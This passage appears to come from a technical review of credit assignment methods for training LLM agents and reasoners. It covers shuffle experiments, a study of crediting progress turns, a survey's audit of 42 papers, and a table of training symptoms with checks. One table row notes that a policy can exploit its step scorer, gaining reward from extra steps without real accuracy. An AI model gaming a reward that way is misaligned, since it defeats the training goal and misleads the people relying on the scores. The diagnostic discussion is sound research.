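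The search results come from *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), where F1 measures the overlap between the given and correct answers. The shuffle exchanged credits between searches at the same position in different attempts at the same question. About a third of the improvement over outcome-only training remained after the shuffle, so that part didn't depend on crediting the right search. Matching positions is useful because a shuffle within one attempt also removes any general preference for early or late steps, which can make such a preference look like accurate credit.

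Zhou and colleagues found that crediting the turns with visible progress worked about as well as crediting random turns, and both did worse than uniform credit. They argue that concentrating credit hurts regardless of which turns receive it. Success required a chain of five to eight tool calls, such as finding the customer and the order, but in 98% of attempts all the visible progress occurred at a single turn, when the database changed.

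The evidence against concentrated credit is fairly strong, since the deficit also appeared with 32 seeds on a Llama-based agent. The evidence that placement doesn't matter is weaker. The interval for the difference between random and progress turns runs from −0.07 to +0.10, which is wide enough to include a useful benefit. Visible progress is also a poor estimate of advantage, because a lookup can raise the chance of success without changing the database. The experiment therefore leaves open whether accurate credit would beat uniform credit.

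### What published papers report

Chenchen Zhang's survey includes an audit of 42 papers that introduce credit assignment methods. For each paper, it records whether and where the full text reports certain facts.

| Item | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that credits whole attempts | 40 |
| Same model, data and budget in the comparison | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| Test that removes or changes the credit rule | 39 |
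| Extra cost of the credit rule as a number | 21, plus 2 with an indirect measure |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| Repeated evaluation only | 7 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly every paper tests its credit rule by removing or changing part of it, but fewer than half compare methods using the same model, data and budget, and fewer than a quarter repeat the training. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning tasks repeats it, compared with nine of the 27 on agents. Many published gains could therefore be partly due to extra computation or chance.

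The counts in the table come from a survey that is a single-author preprint. Its 42 papers are not a random sample of the 56 main methods it covers, so the percentages may not hold for the field. Two researchers independently coded six other features of each paper, such as whether its method addresses limited replay, and agreed on 223 of 252 judgements (88.5%). The survey reports no comparable check for the counts in the table. When a paper lacks an item, readers can't judge that part of the evidence, but the method may still work.

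### Symptoms and checks

Some credit problems show up during training. Recomputing the weights on saved attempts is often the cheapest check because it requires no new training.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs keep shrinking | Discounting; λ below 1 with a biased value model; step scores that favour few steps | Recompute weights at γ = 1 and λ = 1. Plot predicted value by position. Check accuracy on hard problems. |
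| Wrong answers keep growing | Discounting a negative reward; dividing by each attempt's length; a value model that is too optimistic after failures with λ below 1 | Track the length of right and wrong answers separately. Compare the weights on short and long failures. |
| Early tokens never change | γ or λ removes nearly all of the final reward; the value model is uninformative early on | Calculate $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-1}$ for typical lengths. Compare changes at early and late tokens of similar uncertainty. |
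| Step scores rise but accuracy stays flat | The policy exploits the scorer; the scorer is out of date; extra steps add reward | Read the highest-scoring failures. Duplicate a step and rescore. Compare scores with fresh continuations. |
| Most groups have no signal | Prompts are too easy or too hard; groups are too small | Count groups with only successes and groups with only failures separately. Change the prompts or the group size. |

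A test can also miss a real difference between credit rules when most groups provide no signal because their rewards are all the same. Haiyue Zhang compared hindsight credit with and without information about the outcome in a short training test. Only 7 of 96 groups in the version with that information contained different rewards. After six updates, the two versions differed by 1.6 points, with an interval from about −10 to +7. With so few informative groups, the test was unlikely to detect an effect even if the credit rule was useful.
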